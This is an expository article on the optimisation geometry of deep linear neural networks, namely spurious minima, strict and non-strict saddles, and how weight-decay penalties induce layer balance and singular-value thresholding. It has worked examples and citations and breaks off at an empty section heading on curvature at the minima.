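# The loss surface of linear neural networks trained with weight penalties: local minima and saddle points

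## What is a regularised deep linear network, and what are spurious minima and strict saddles?

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions, the nonlinear steps that normally sit between layers. It multiplies an input vector x by weight matrices W₁, W₂, …, W_L in turn, so its output is W_L⋯W₂W₁x. The product M = W_L⋯W₁, called the end-to-end matrix, is a single matrix, so the network can compute only what one matrix can. Training differs from linear regression because the algorithm changes the entries of all L matrices, and the training error, plotted over those entries, forms a curved surface with valleys and passes. A regularised network's training objective also includes a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

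Gradient-based training moves downhill on this surface, so what matters most is whether the surface has spurious local minima and whether its saddles are strict. A spurious local minimum is one that is higher than the lowest point on the surface. A saddle is a flat point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum, and it is strict if the surface bends downward there in at least one direction. With a penalty and two weight matrices, the surface has no spurious minima and all its saddles are strict. With three or more matrices, spurious minima appear, but the saddles are still strict except at finitely many penalty strengths.

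### The network and its squared loss

A linear network multiplies its input by a matrix M, the product of its weight matrices. The number of weight matrices is the depth L, so a network with one hidden layer has L = 2. If the columns of X are the n training inputs and the columns of T are the corresponding target outputs, the squared loss is (1/n)‖MX − T‖², where ‖·‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output, M can be any matrix of its shape. A narrower hidden layer limits the rank of M.

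The smallest case has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Its weights are two numbers a and b, and for a single training example with input 1 and target 1 the loss is

f(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

*On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) introduces the subject with half the function (ab − 1)². In terms of the product m = ab, the loss (m − 1)² is a parabola, which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. In terms of a and b, the loss is not convex, because the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0 but the origin, halfway between them, has loss 1. The non-convexity comes entirely from multiplying one weight by another, which is why *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as linear in their inputs but highly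 nonlinear in their parameters.

The level curves of f are hyperbolas ab = constant. The loss is zero along both branches of ab = 1, equals 1 on the two axes, and lies below 1 exactly where ab is between 0 and 2. Larger networks have the same kind of valley because replacing W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂P⁻¹ leaves M unchanged for any invertible matrix P of the right size. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, use this invariance to show that the unpenalised loss has infinitely many global minima, none of them isolated.

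### Why researchers study it

Deep linear networks are not needed for prediction, since least squares gives the best single matrix in closed form. They are useful because they keep some behaviours of practical networks without the activation functions. Simon and colleagues list surfaces dominated by saddles, learning that proceeds in abrupt stages, and a strong dependence of the final solution on the starting weights. They compare the model to the harmonic oscillator in physics, a simple system that physicists can solve exactly and then use as a guide to harder ones. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (Nam and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a phenomenon already occurs in a layered linear model, the layers are enough to produce it, so theorists need not look to the activation functions or the details of the dataset for its cause.

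An effect found in a linear model can arise from layers alone, but a nonlinear network may also have effects that the linear model lacks.

### Whitened data and the target matrix Y

The theory becomes much cleaner when the inputs are whitened, which means that they have mean zero and the identity matrix as their covariance, so that XXᵀ/n = I. Expanding the squared loss gives

(1/n)‖MX − T‖² = (1/n)‖MX‖² − (2/n)⟨M, TXᵀ⟩ + (1/n)‖T‖²,

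where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Whitening turns the first term into ‖M‖². With Y = TXᵀ/n, the whole expression becomes ‖M − Y‖² plus a constant that does not depend on the weights. Dropping a constant moves no minimum and no saddle, so training the network amounts to factorising the target matrix Y into L factors.

If the inputs are 1 and −1 with targets 3 and −1, then Y = (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the average squared error of a network with end-to-end value m is (m − 2)² + 1. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2025) also treats network training as matrix factorisation when the input covariance is the identity.

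Only the singular values of Y matter here. Every matrix can be written as Y = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and Σ has non-negative numbers y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal numbers are the singular values, the factors by which Y stretches space along perpendicular directions. For example, the matrix with rows (0, −3) and (1, 0) has singular values 3 and 1.

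### The penalised loss and weight decay

Adding the penalty gives the function that the theory analyses:

F(W₁, …, W_L) = ‖W_L⋯W₁ − Y‖² + λ₁‖W₁‖² + … + λ_L‖W_L‖².

The positive numbers λ₁, …, λ_L set the penalty strength for each layer, and unless stated otherwise they all equal λ. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) studies F in this form and shows that rescaling the layers turns a problem with unequal strengths into one with equal strengths. Rotations do not change the Frobenius norm, so the first and last layers can absorb U and V without changing the penalty. The shape of the surface therefore depends on Y only through its singular values.

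Without the penalty, the loss depends on the weights only through their product M, so we can treat the product as one matrix. The penalty removes this simplification because two networks that compute the same function can then have different losses. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have product 1, but their penalties are 2λ and 100.01λ.

Whitening also matters more once there is a penalty. If the inputs are not whitened but have an invertible covariance C, replacing W₁ with W₁C^(1/2) returns the unpenalised loss to the factorisation form. But the penalty still applies to the original W₁, and it is not an ordinary squared norm of W₁C^(1/2). Chen and colleagues therefore restrict their analysis to whitened inputs, which they call orthogonal, whereas the unpenalised theory covers general data.

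Engineers usually know the penalty as weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, trace it to the 1980s and call it ubiquitous in the training of deep networks. The penalty term λ‖W‖² in F has gradient 2λW, so a gradient step of size η multiplies W by (1 − 2ηλ) in addition to the step that reduces the error. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the penalty shrinks the weights by 0.2 per cent at each step.

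*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proves that the equivalence holds for plain gradient descent, including the stochastic version that uses a random batch of data at each step. It fails for Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Adam divides the penalty's gradient as well, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. The paper's remedy, AdamW, applies the shrinkage outside that division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical decay setting for training language models with AdamW. AdamW's steps do not follow the gradient of F, so a theorem about the critical points of F need not describe where AdamW converges.

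### Minima, saddles and curvature

The gradient is the vector of first partial derivatives of the loss. The gradient of f(a, b) = (ab − 1)² is (2b(ab − 1), 2a(ab − 1)), which equals (4, 2) at the point (1, 2). A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. The critical points of f are the origin and every point on the hyperbola ab = 1.

The Hessian, the matrix of second partial derivatives, describes how the surface bends. A negative eigenvalue means that the surface bends downward along the corresponding eigenvector. At the origin, the Hessian of f has eigenvalue −2 in the direction (1, 1) and +2 in the direction (1, −1).

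Chen and colleagues prove that when every layer has a penalty of equal strength, neighbouring layers are balanced at every critical point: W_lW_lᵀ = W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1}. All layers therefore share the same non-zero singular values. With two scalar weights, the condition reduces to a² = b². The point (2, ½) is a critical point of f, but adding any such penalty, however small, stops it from being one.

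A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby, and a global minimum has no lower point anywhere. Every point on ab = 1 is a global minimum of f. A spurious local minimum is a local minimum whose loss is higher than the global minimum. A penalised network with three scalar weights supplies an example:

(abc − 1)² + 0.1(a² + b² + c²).

The loss is 1 at the origin. It is higher at every nearby point because, for small weights, the penalty grows with the square of their size, while the product abc grows only with the cube. But at (1, 1, 1) the loss is 0.3.

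A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. It is strict if the Hessian there has a negative eigenvalue, as at the origin of f, and non-strict otherwise. The unpenalised loss (abc − 1)² has a non-strict saddle at the origin. All its second derivatives are zero there, but moving to (t, t, t) for a small positive t lowers the loss, and moving to (−t, t, t) raises it. More generally, Bah and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learning deep linear neural networks* that without a penalty the origin is a saddle whenever XTᵀ is not zero, and that it is strict for two weight matrices and non-strict for three or more.

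Knowing that the Hessian at a critical point has no negative eigenvalues is not enough to classify the point. Wendin and Altafini give the example x⁴/4, whose second derivative is zero at its global minimum, x = 0. Classifying such points requires more than second derivatives, and this is much of the work in classifying the critical points of deep networks.

Gradient methods that start from a random point almost never converge to a strict saddle. The surface around a non-strict saddle, however, is often so flat that training slows severely, and an engineer may stop it too early.

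A loss surface is benign if it has no spurious local minima and all its saddles are strict, and partially benign if only one of these conditions holds. It has the strict saddle property if every critical point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle. A surface with this property can still contain spurious minima.

### Which property holds where

The table sets out what holds for the squared loss, with whitened data in the penalised row.

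| | Two weight matrices (L = 2) | Three or more (L ≥ 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Without a penalty | No spurious minima; every saddle is strict | No spurious minima; some saddles are non-strict |
| With a penalty | No spurious minima; every saddle is strict | Spurious minima occur; every saddle is strict except at finitely many penalty strengths |

Along the top row, the only change with extra depth is that some saddles are no longer strict. Lejay and colleagues prove that there are no spurious minima at any depth, assuming only that the input matrix has full rank. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) shows that networks with three or more weight matrices have both strict and non-strict saddles.

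The bottom row comes from the analysis by Chen and colleagues, who use earlier results for two matrices and classify every critical point for three or more. The two rows for deep networks show that the penalty removes the non-strict saddles at almost every strength but introduces spurious minima. There are at most as many exceptional strengths as Y has distinct positive singular values, so a strength drawn at random from a continuous range avoids them with probability 1. Spurious minima are not confined to exceptional strengths, because the origin is always a local minimum of a deep penalised network. They disappear under a very strong penalty, but only because the origin is then the sole critical point, so the trained network outputs zero for every input.

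In *How regularization affects the critical points in linear networks*, Taghvaei and colleagues (2017) found that a penalty restricts the number and type of critical points, but can also create saddles where the unpenalised loss has none.

Published results can seem to contradict the table because their conventions differ. According to Kamber and Parhi (2026), a theorem by the computer scientist Kenji Kawaguchi shows that the unpenalised surface is benign for up to three layers. That count includes the input layer, so three layers mean two weight matrices. The scale of the penalty strength also varies. Kamber and Parhi divide theirs by the depth, so their λ is L times the λ in F. Wendin and Altafini put a factor of one half in front of both the error and the penalty, which leaves λ unchanged.

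## What does the loss surface look like without a weight penalty?

Without a penalty, every local minimum of a linear network's squared loss is a global minimum, whatever the network's depth. Proving this took nearly three decades, and most of the progress came from removing assumptions about the data.

### Two weight matrices

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, studied networks with one hidden layer of p units and as many outputs as inputs, where p is at most the number of inputs. They assumed that the input covariance is invertible and that a matrix built from the data has distinct positive eigenvalues. For whitened inputs, the second assumption means that the target matrix Y has distinct positive singular values.

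Under these assumptions, keeping the parts of Y that correspond to any p of its singular values and deleting the rest gives the end-to-end matrix M at some critical point. Every critical point with full-rank weight matrices arises in this way. Its loss is the sum of the squares of the deleted singular values, so keeping the p largest gives the global minimum. Every other choice gives a saddle, and all critical points with rank-deficient weights are also saddles. With ten inputs, ten outputs and three hidden units, 119 of the 120 choices give saddles.

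Suppose that Y is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and that the network has one hidden unit. The best it can do is keep the 3, for a loss of 1. The weights W₁ = (0, 1) and W₂ = (0, 1)ᵀ keep the 1 instead, for a loss of 9. Changing them to W₁ = (3t, 1) and W₂ = (t, 1)ᵀ gives the loss

9 − 8t² + 9t⁴,

which falls as soon as t leaves zero. The negative t² term makes this saddle strict. The coefficient 8 is 3² − 1², the difference between the squares of the omitted and the kept singular value. Wendin and Altafini show that the same rotation works at any depth whenever the network has kept a smaller singular value and omitted a larger one.

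In a separate early paper, Baldi noted that saddles with lower loss have fewer directions of escape and might slow gradient descent. Baldi and Hornik also remarked that the main features of the surface carry over to networks with several hidden layers, but gave no proof.

### Any depth

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, treated that remark as a conjecture and proved it. For any number of layers of any widths, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. The theorem still assumes full-rank data matrices, distinct eigenvalues and no more outputs than inputs. Because deep networks have non-strict saddles, Kawaguchi could not prove the theorem from the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues alone.

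Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, gave a simpler proof that assumes only that the inputs and targets have full row rank. They compare training the network with optimizing M directly, where the rank of M can be at most the width of the narrowest layer. The second problem has no spurious local minima, so it is enough to show that every local minimum in the weights gives a local minimum in M.

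This is not obvious, because small changes to the weights may not reach every nearby M. Take one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, with W₁ = 0 and W₂ = (1, 0)ᵀ. The product W₂W₁ is the zero vector. Small changes to the weights can turn it into (0.01, 0.001)ᵀ but never into (0, 0.01)ᵀ, so they may be unable to lower the loss even when changing only the second output would lower it.

Lu and Kawaguchi show that a local minimum is global by moving its weights without changing the loss. If all weight matrices but one stay fixed, the loss is an ordinary least-squares problem in the remaining matrix. When that matrix is rank-deficient, some of its optimal values have full rank, and a small enough step towards one of them reaches another local minimum with the same loss. Repeating this brings M, the product of the weight matrices, to the highest rank that the widths allow. At such a point,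 every nearby matrix of permitted rank is a product of nearby weights, so M is a local minimum of the rank-limited problem and therefore a global one.

For networks with two weight matrices, *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks* (Zhu, Soudry and colleagues, 2018) removes the full-rank condition on the targets. It proves that there are no spurious minima and that all saddles are strict if the inputs have full row rank. The condition on the targets excluded data generated by a low-rank linear map, which is a natural case for a network with a narrow hidden layer.

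### Other losses

In *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, Laurent and von Brecht (2017) replaced the squared loss with any convex differentiable function of M, including the logistic and cross-entropy losses used for classification. They assume nothing about the data, but they require every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output.

The example with W₁ = 0 and W₂ = (1, 0)ᵀ shows how their proof works. Suppose these weights are a local minimum. Changing W₂ to (1, δ)ᵀ leaves the product M at zero, so for small δ the new weights are also a local minimum. The derivative with respect to W₁ must be zero at both points, so the loss, as a function of M, has zero slope in the directions (1, 0) and (1, δ), and therefore in every direction. A convex function with zero slope at a point has its global minimum there.

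The argument needs a loss with a well-defined slope. Laurent and von Brecht give a counterexample that, up to a constant, is

f(x, y) = |x| + max(1 − y, 0).

The minimum of f is 0, at points such as (0, 1). At the weights above, the product is (0, 0) and the loss is 1. Nearby weights can only reach products with |y| ≤ |x|/2, where the loss is at least 1 + |x|/2. The weights are therefore a spurious local minimum, although f is convex.

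The proof also fails if the network has a bottleneck, because the loss may then have a non-zero gradient at every M the network can compute. Lu and Kawaguchi's theorem allows bottlenecks, but only for the squared loss.

*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) strengthens the result for networks without bottlenecks. If all critical points of the loss in M are global minima, factorising M into layers adds only saddles. A critical point of the network is then a global minimum if the gradient with respect to M is zero, and a saddle otherwise.

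### Why extra layers flatten some saddles

These theorems leave open how steeply the surface falls away from its saddles. The origin shows why depth matters. Expanding the squared loss gives

‖W_L⋯W₁ − Y‖² = ‖Y‖² − 2⟨W_L⋯W₁, Y⟩ + ‖W_L⋯W₁‖².

Near the origin, the middle term is the largest non-constant term, and it has degree L in the weights. With two matrices it is quadratic, so the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2yᵢ and −2yᵢ for each singular value yᵢ of Y. For (ab − 1)², these are 2 and −2. With three or more matrices the middle term is cubic or higher, so the Hessian at the origin is zero, as it is for (abc − 1)², and the saddle is non-strict.

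Even some distance from the saddle at the origin, the slope is much smaller with three weights than with two. The slope of (ab − 1)² in each weight has size about 0.02 at a = b = 0.01, while the slope of (abc − 1)² in each weight has size about 0.0002 at a = b = c = 0.01.

Some saddles of deep networks are less flat than this. The critical points of (abc − 1)² with abc = 0 are the points on the three coordinate axes, where at least two weights are zero. At (0, 0, c), the Hessian has eigenvalues 2c and −2c, so every point on the axes except the origin is a strict saddle. The downward curvature shrinks to zero as c approaches zero.

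Kawaguchi showed that a saddle is strict if the product of all the layers between the first and the last has rank equal to the smallest hidden width. In the scalar example, this condition is that b is not zero, so it covers (0, b, 0) but not (0, 0, c), which is also strict.

### Sorting the critical points by rank

Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz found a necessary and sufficient condition in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2024). They keep Kawaguchi's assumptions about the data and do not restrict the hidden widths.

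As in the two-matrix case, M at a critical point keeps some singular values of Y and sets the others to zero. Let r be the rank of M, and let r_max be the width of the narrowest layer, including the input and output. The type of critical point depends on which singular values M keeps and on the ranks of certain partial products of the weights.

For whitened data, these products are the two blocks left after removing two layers, W_i and W_j, with i > j. The inner block, W_{i−1}⋯W_{j+1}, contains the layers between them. The outer block, W_{j−1}⋯W₁YᵀW_L⋯W_{i+1}, contains the layers outside them, joined through Yᵀ. A product with no factors is the identity. Both blocks always have rank at least r. The critical point is "tightened" if, for every pair of layers, at least one of the two blocks has rank exactly r.

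The classification is then:

- If r = r_max and M keeps the r largest singular values, the point is a global minimum.
- If M keeps a smaller singular value and omits a larger one, the point is a strict saddle.
- If r < r_max, M keeps the r largest singular values and the point is not tightened, it is a strict saddle.
- If r < r_max, M keeps the r largest singular values and the point is tightened, it is a non-strict saddle.

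The rank condition arises because curvature measures second-order effects, which come from changing at most two layers together. When M already keeps the r largest singular values, the loss can fall only if M gains another part of Y, which raises its rank. If the inner or the outer block has rank only r, the parts of Y already in M take up all of that block's rank, so changing the two layers cannot add a new part at second order. The loss can still fall, but only through terms of third order or higher.

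With two weight matrices, there is only one pair to check. Its inner block is the identity and its outer block is Yᵀ. Both have rank at least r_max, so no critical point with r < r_max is tightened, and every saddle is therefore strict. With three or more weight matrices, a critical point is tightened whenever three of them have rank r. Both strict and non-strict saddles then exist for every r below r_max.

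For the diagonal Y with entries 3 and 1, and hidden layers at least two units wide, the critical points fall into four groups:

| Singular values that M keeps | Loss | L = 2 | L ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Strict saddle | Strict or non-strict saddle |
| 1 | 9 | Strict saddle | Strict saddle |
| 3 | 1 | Strict saddle | Strict or non-strict saddle |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | Global minimum | Global minimum |

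At a non-strict saddle, M is therefore the best possible fit of its rank, which makes the point easy to mistake for a finished result. Achour and colleagues tested how long an optimiser stays near such points. They used Adam to train linear networks with five weight matrices on random data, starting from points whose distance to a saddle was about 10 per cent of the saddle's norm. Adam quickly left the strict saddles, but near the non-strict ones the loss usually stayed on a plateau for many passes through the data.

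Wendin and Altafini add that the loss can still be decreased from a non-strict saddle, even though the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue there. If one critical point keeps all the singular values that another keeps and at least one more, the loss falls steadily along some path from the second point to the first. In the example with three layers, let every weight matrix be diagonal with entries ∛3 and ∛s. As s rises from 0 to 1, M changes from the matrix that keeps only the singular value 3 to Y, and the loss (1 − s)² falls from 1 to 0.

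They also point out that a strict saddle can behave like a non-strict one for special starting weights. Suppose three diagonal layers have kept the 1 and omitted the 3. The saddle is strict because rotating the weights towards the missing direction lowers the loss at second order. But gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, keeps diagonal weights diagonal, so it never makes that rotation. Among diagonal networks, the missing part contributes (abc − 3)² to the loss, where a, b and c are the three layers' diagonal entries for the missing direction, and this term is flat to second order at the origin. A random start avoids the problem because random weights are diagonal with probability zero.

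### Rescaling and unbounded valleys

Baldi and Hornik had already noted that neighbouring layers can be rescaled by an invertible matrix and its inverse without changing the loss. In a deeper network, this can be done independently at every hidden layer. Achour and colleagues prove that such a rescaling maps critical points to critical points of the same type, preserving whether a saddle is strict. Since the invertible matrices can be arbitrarily large, every set of critical points with the same loss extends to infinity.

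Wide layers add a second way to change the weights without changing the output. With one input, two hidden units and one output, the weights W₁ = (1, 5)ᵀ and W₂ = (1, 0) have the product W₂W₁ = 1. The second hidden unit's outgoing weight is 0, so its incoming weight, here 5, can take any value. Achour and colleagues derive an explicit formula for all global minima, which includes both the invertible matrices and these free weights.

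Wendin and Altafini state that each set of critical points with the same loss has dimension at least the sum of the squared hidden widths. This formula is right for the global minima when all layers have the same width, but it is too high for a network with one hidden layer that is wider than both the input and the output. The network with two hidden units has four weights, and its minima for Y = 1 satisfy the single equation a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1, so they form a three-dimensional surface. The formula gives four dimensions.

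Points in the same valley have equal loss but not equal curvature. At a minimum of (ab − 1)², the Hessian has eigenvalue 0 along the valley and 2(a² + b²) across it. The second eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1). A weight penalty adds a multiple of the same quantity, a² + b², to the loss, so it favours the points where the two layers are balanced.

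## What does a weight penalty do to the matrix the network computes?

A weight penalty applies to each layer separately, but at a global minimum, the end-to-end matrix M has the same singular vectors as the target Y and differs only in its singular values. With two weight matrices, each singular value of M is λ less than the corresponding one of Y, or zero if that would be negative. With three or more, the small singular values of Y become zero in M, and the large ones barely change.

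### Why the layers are balanced

At a critical point of F, the gradient with respect to every layer is zero. For layer l this means

A_lᵀ(M − Y)B_lᵀ + λW_l = 0,

where A_l = W_L⋯W_{l+1} is the product of the layers after l, and B_l = W_{l−1}⋯W₁ is the product of the layers before it. Chen and colleagues multiply this equation on the right by W_lᵀ, and the equation for layer l + 1 on the left by W_{l+1}ᵀ. Both equations then contain the same first term, A_lᵀ(M − Y)B_{l+1}ᵀ. Subtracting one from the other leaves

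λ(W_lW_lᵀ − W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1}) = 0,

which is the balance condition. If λ is zero, the subtraction gives only 0 = 0, so critical points of the unpenalised loss need not be balanced. If the layers have different penalty strengths, λ_lW_lW_lᵀ equals λ_{l+1}W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1}, and a layer with four times the penalty of its neighbour has singular values half as large.

Balance also ties the layers to M. With two layers,

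MMᵀ = W₂W₁W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ = W₂(W₂ᵀW₂)W₂ᵀ = (W₂W₂ᵀ)².

Repeating the substitution for L layers gives MMᵀ = (W_LW_Lᵀ)^L. If the layers have singular values s₁, s₂, …, then M has singular values s₁^L, s₂^L, ….

The penalty also removes the unbounded valleys of the unpenalised loss. Chen and colleagues point out that the only rescalings between neighbouring layers that still leave the loss unchanged are those by orthogonal matrices, which preserve the size of the weights. For example, the scalar loss (ab − 1)² has a hyperbola of global minima, ab = 1. Adding the penalty 0.1(a² + b²) leaves only two global minima, at a = b = √0.9 and a = b = −√0.9.

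### The cheapest way to build a matrix

All sets of weights with the same product M have the same error. A global minimum must therefore have the smallest penalty among them.

L scalar weights with product m have a penalty of at least Lλ|m|^(2/L), by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The penalty equals this minimum when all the squared weights are equal. For example, three weights with product 8 have penalty 12λ if they are (2, 2, 2) but 66λ if they are (8, 1, 1).

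For matrices, the smallest penalty is the same expression summed over the singular values σᵢ of M:

Lλ(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …).

The case of two layers has a short proof. Write M = UΣVᵀ, keeping only the singular vectors with positive singular values. The sum of the singular values is then

⟨W₂ᵀU, W₁V⟩ ≤ ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ ≤ ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²).

The left-hand inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that multiplying by U or V cannot increase the norm. Kamber and Parhi prove the result for any depth by replacing Cauchy–Schwarz with a version of Hölder's inequality for singular values. Setting W₁ = Σ^(1/L)Vᵀ, W_L = UΣ^(1/L) and every layer between them to Σ^(1/L) reaches the bound. This requires each hidden layer to be at least as wide as the rank of M.

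With L = 2, the minimum penalty is 2λ times the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values and is convex. With L ≥ 3, the exponent 2/L on the singular values is below 1, and the minimum penalty is not convex. In a three-layer network, it is 3λ for both diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), but about 3.78λ for their average, diag(½, ½). In a two-layer network, it is 2λ for all three matrices.

The Schatten-p norm of M is (σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p). For p below 1 it violates the triangle inequality, so it is only a quasi-norm. The penalty is Lλ times the Schatten-p quasi-norm raised to the power p, where p = 2/L.

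Ongie and Parhi (2026) point out in *Representation Costs in Data Science* that the sum approaches the rank of M as L grows, because σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every positive σ. A singular value of 0.01 contributes 0.01 to the sum at L = 2, about 0.05 at L = 3 and about 0.91 at L = 100. They also note that the cost depends on the architecture as well as on M. For convolutional linear networks, for example, the cost favours sparsity in the Fourier transform.

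This argument holds for any error term that depends only on M. *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (Wang, Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) states the equivalence for a general loss. It also states that if some M fits the data perfectly, the solution approaches the perfect fit with the smallest Schatten penalty as the penalty strength goes to zero.

A weight penalty matters when many matrices fit the data. Suppose the loss depends on only three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, all of which should equal 1, and leaves the fourth entry t free. Without a penalty, every value of t is equally good. With a very weak penalty, the global minimum of a two-layer network is close to the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. The squared nuclear norm is 3 + t² + 2|t − 1|, which is smallest at t = 1, so that matrix is the rank-one matrix of ones.

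Unbalanced weights have a larger penalty than the minimum for the same M, but the excess is temporary. Under gradient flow on F, the same subtraction as before shows that W_lW_lᵀ − W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} shrinks in proportion to e^(−4λt), where t is time. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) uses this to argue that training a deep linear network with weight decay soon amounts to training M with the Schatten penalty.

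### One problem for each singular value

The global problem is now to choose a matrix M that minimises

‖M − Y‖² + Lλ(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …).

For whitened data and the squared loss, it splits into separate problems with one unknown each. In the expanded error, ‖M‖² − 2⟨M, Y⟩ + ‖Y‖², rotating the singular vectors of M changes only the middle term. By von Neumann's trace inequality, ⟨M, Y⟩ is at most the sum of the products of the ordered singular values of M and Y, and it reaches this bound when the singular vectors line up. The best M therefore has the singular vectors of Y. For each singular value y of Y, the corresponding singular value m of M minimises

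φ(m) = (m − y)² + Lλm^(2/L), for m ≥ 0.

A larger y never gives a smaller m. Chen and colleagues show that a network whose narrowest hidden layer has width k solves this problem for the k largest singular values of Y and sets the rest to zero.

This reduction covers the global minima of F. When L ≥ 3, F can also have local minima at other matrices.

### Two layers subtract, deeper networks cut off

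With two layers, φ(m) = (m − y)² + 2λm, and its derivative is zero at m = y − λ. The minimum over m ≥ 0 is at this point if y > λ and at m = 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding.

Cai, Candès and Shen (2008), in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion*, prove that shrinking the singular values solves the nuclear-norm problem for any matrix. They use this to fill in matrices with missing entries, such as a table of film ratings in which each viewer has rated only a few films. Their algorithm alternates between shrinking the singular values and correcting the known entries. It recovered matrices of rank about 10 with nearly a billion unknown entries from about 0.4 per cent of their entries.

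With three or more layers, setting the derivative of φ to zero gives

m + λ/m^(1 − 2/L) = y.

The penalty now reduces each singular value by λ/m^(1 − 2/L), which decreases as m grows. With λ = 0.1, it reduces a singular value of 10 by about 0.046 in a three-layer network and by 0.1 in a two-layer network. When m is below 1, the reduction in the deeper network is more than λ. At y = 1 + λ, networks of every depth give m = 1, provided λ is small enough for m to be positive.

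Weak singular values disappear because of the penalty's slope near zero. Raising m slightly from zero reduces the error at a rate of 2y. With two layers, the penalty rises at a rate of 2λ, so the change lowers φ whenever y exceeds λ. With three or more layers, the slope of m^(2/L) at zero is infinite, so a small enough increase in m always raises φ, however large y is. Any nonzero minimiser must then be well away from zero, so as y increases, the minimiser stays at zero and then jumps.

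The position of the jump follows from two conditions. At the critical value of y, the positive solution must make the derivative of φ zero, and φ must have the same value there as at m = 0:

y = m + λm^(2/L − 1) and 2y = m + Lλm^(2/L − 1).

Eliminating the power of m gives

m = ((L − 2)λ)^(L/(2L − 2)) and y = m(L − 1)/(L − 2).

This is Kamber and Parhi's formula, converted to the penalty in F. For three layers, the critical value is y = 2λ^(3/4), where the singular value of M jumps from 0 to λ^(3/4), half of y.

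The table applies the rules to Y = diag(2, 1, 0.2) with λ = 0.1.

| Weight matrices | Critical y | Size of jump | M for y = 2 | M for y = 1 | M for y = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | none | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.356 | 0.178 | 1.920 | 0.896 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.513 | 0.342 | 1.928 | 0.894 | 0 |

With three layers, one global minimum has all three weight matrices equal to about diag(1.243, 0.964, 0). The two-layer network computes a matrix of rank three, and the deeper networks compute matrices of rank two.

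The critical value rises with depth partly because F includes a penalty with weight λ for every layer. If the total Lλ stays fixed while the depth grows, the critical value approaches √(Lλ) and the shrinkage of the surviving singular values goes to zero. In that limit, M keeps each singular value with y² > Lλ unchanged and sets the others to zero, which is the solution for a penalty of Lλ times the rank.

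### When the minimiser is unique

With two layers, the problem in M is strictly convex, so the optimal M is always unique. With three or more, Kamber and Parhi prove that all global minima have the same M unless a singular value of Y lies at the critical value. These exceptional targets form a set of measure zero, so a target drawn from a continuous distribution avoids them with probability 1. Repeated singular values of Y do not by themselves make M non-unique, because equal singular values of Y become equal singular values of M.

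At the critical value, more than one product minimises the loss. For three scalar weights with λ = 0.1 and y ≈ 0.356, the products 0 and 0.178 both give the lowest loss, about 0.126. If the target is slightly smaller, the only minimiser is 0, and if it is slightly larger, the only minimiser is near 0.178. Small differences in the data can therefore change the rank of the best solution.

Even when M is unique, the weights need not be, because orthogonal matrices can still rotate the hidden layers. But each layer then has the same norm at every global minimum. For three scalar weights and a target above the critical value, there are exactly four global minima, in which the weights have equal absolute value and either none or two of them are negative.

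The same formula gives the penalty strength above which the global minimum is M = 0, since the whole matrix is zero when the largest singular value y₁ of Y is below the critical value. This happens when λ > (y₁/2)^(4/3) for three layers and when λ ≥ y₁ for two. If y₁ = 2, the thresholds are λ = 1 for three layers and λ = 2 for two. In the two-layer network, the largest singular value of M shrinks gradually to zero as λ approaches the threshold. In the three-layer network, it is still close to 1 just before λ reaches 1, and it is zero just after.

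Kamber and Parhi tested the prediction by training networks with three or four weight matrices on random targets for 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Above the predicted penalty strength, the product of the trained matrices collapsed to zero. They searched over training settings at each penalty strength because gradient descent can otherwise stop at a local minimum that is not global. The experiment therefore supports the formula for the global minimum but does not show what a single ordinary training run would find.

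### Curvature at the minima

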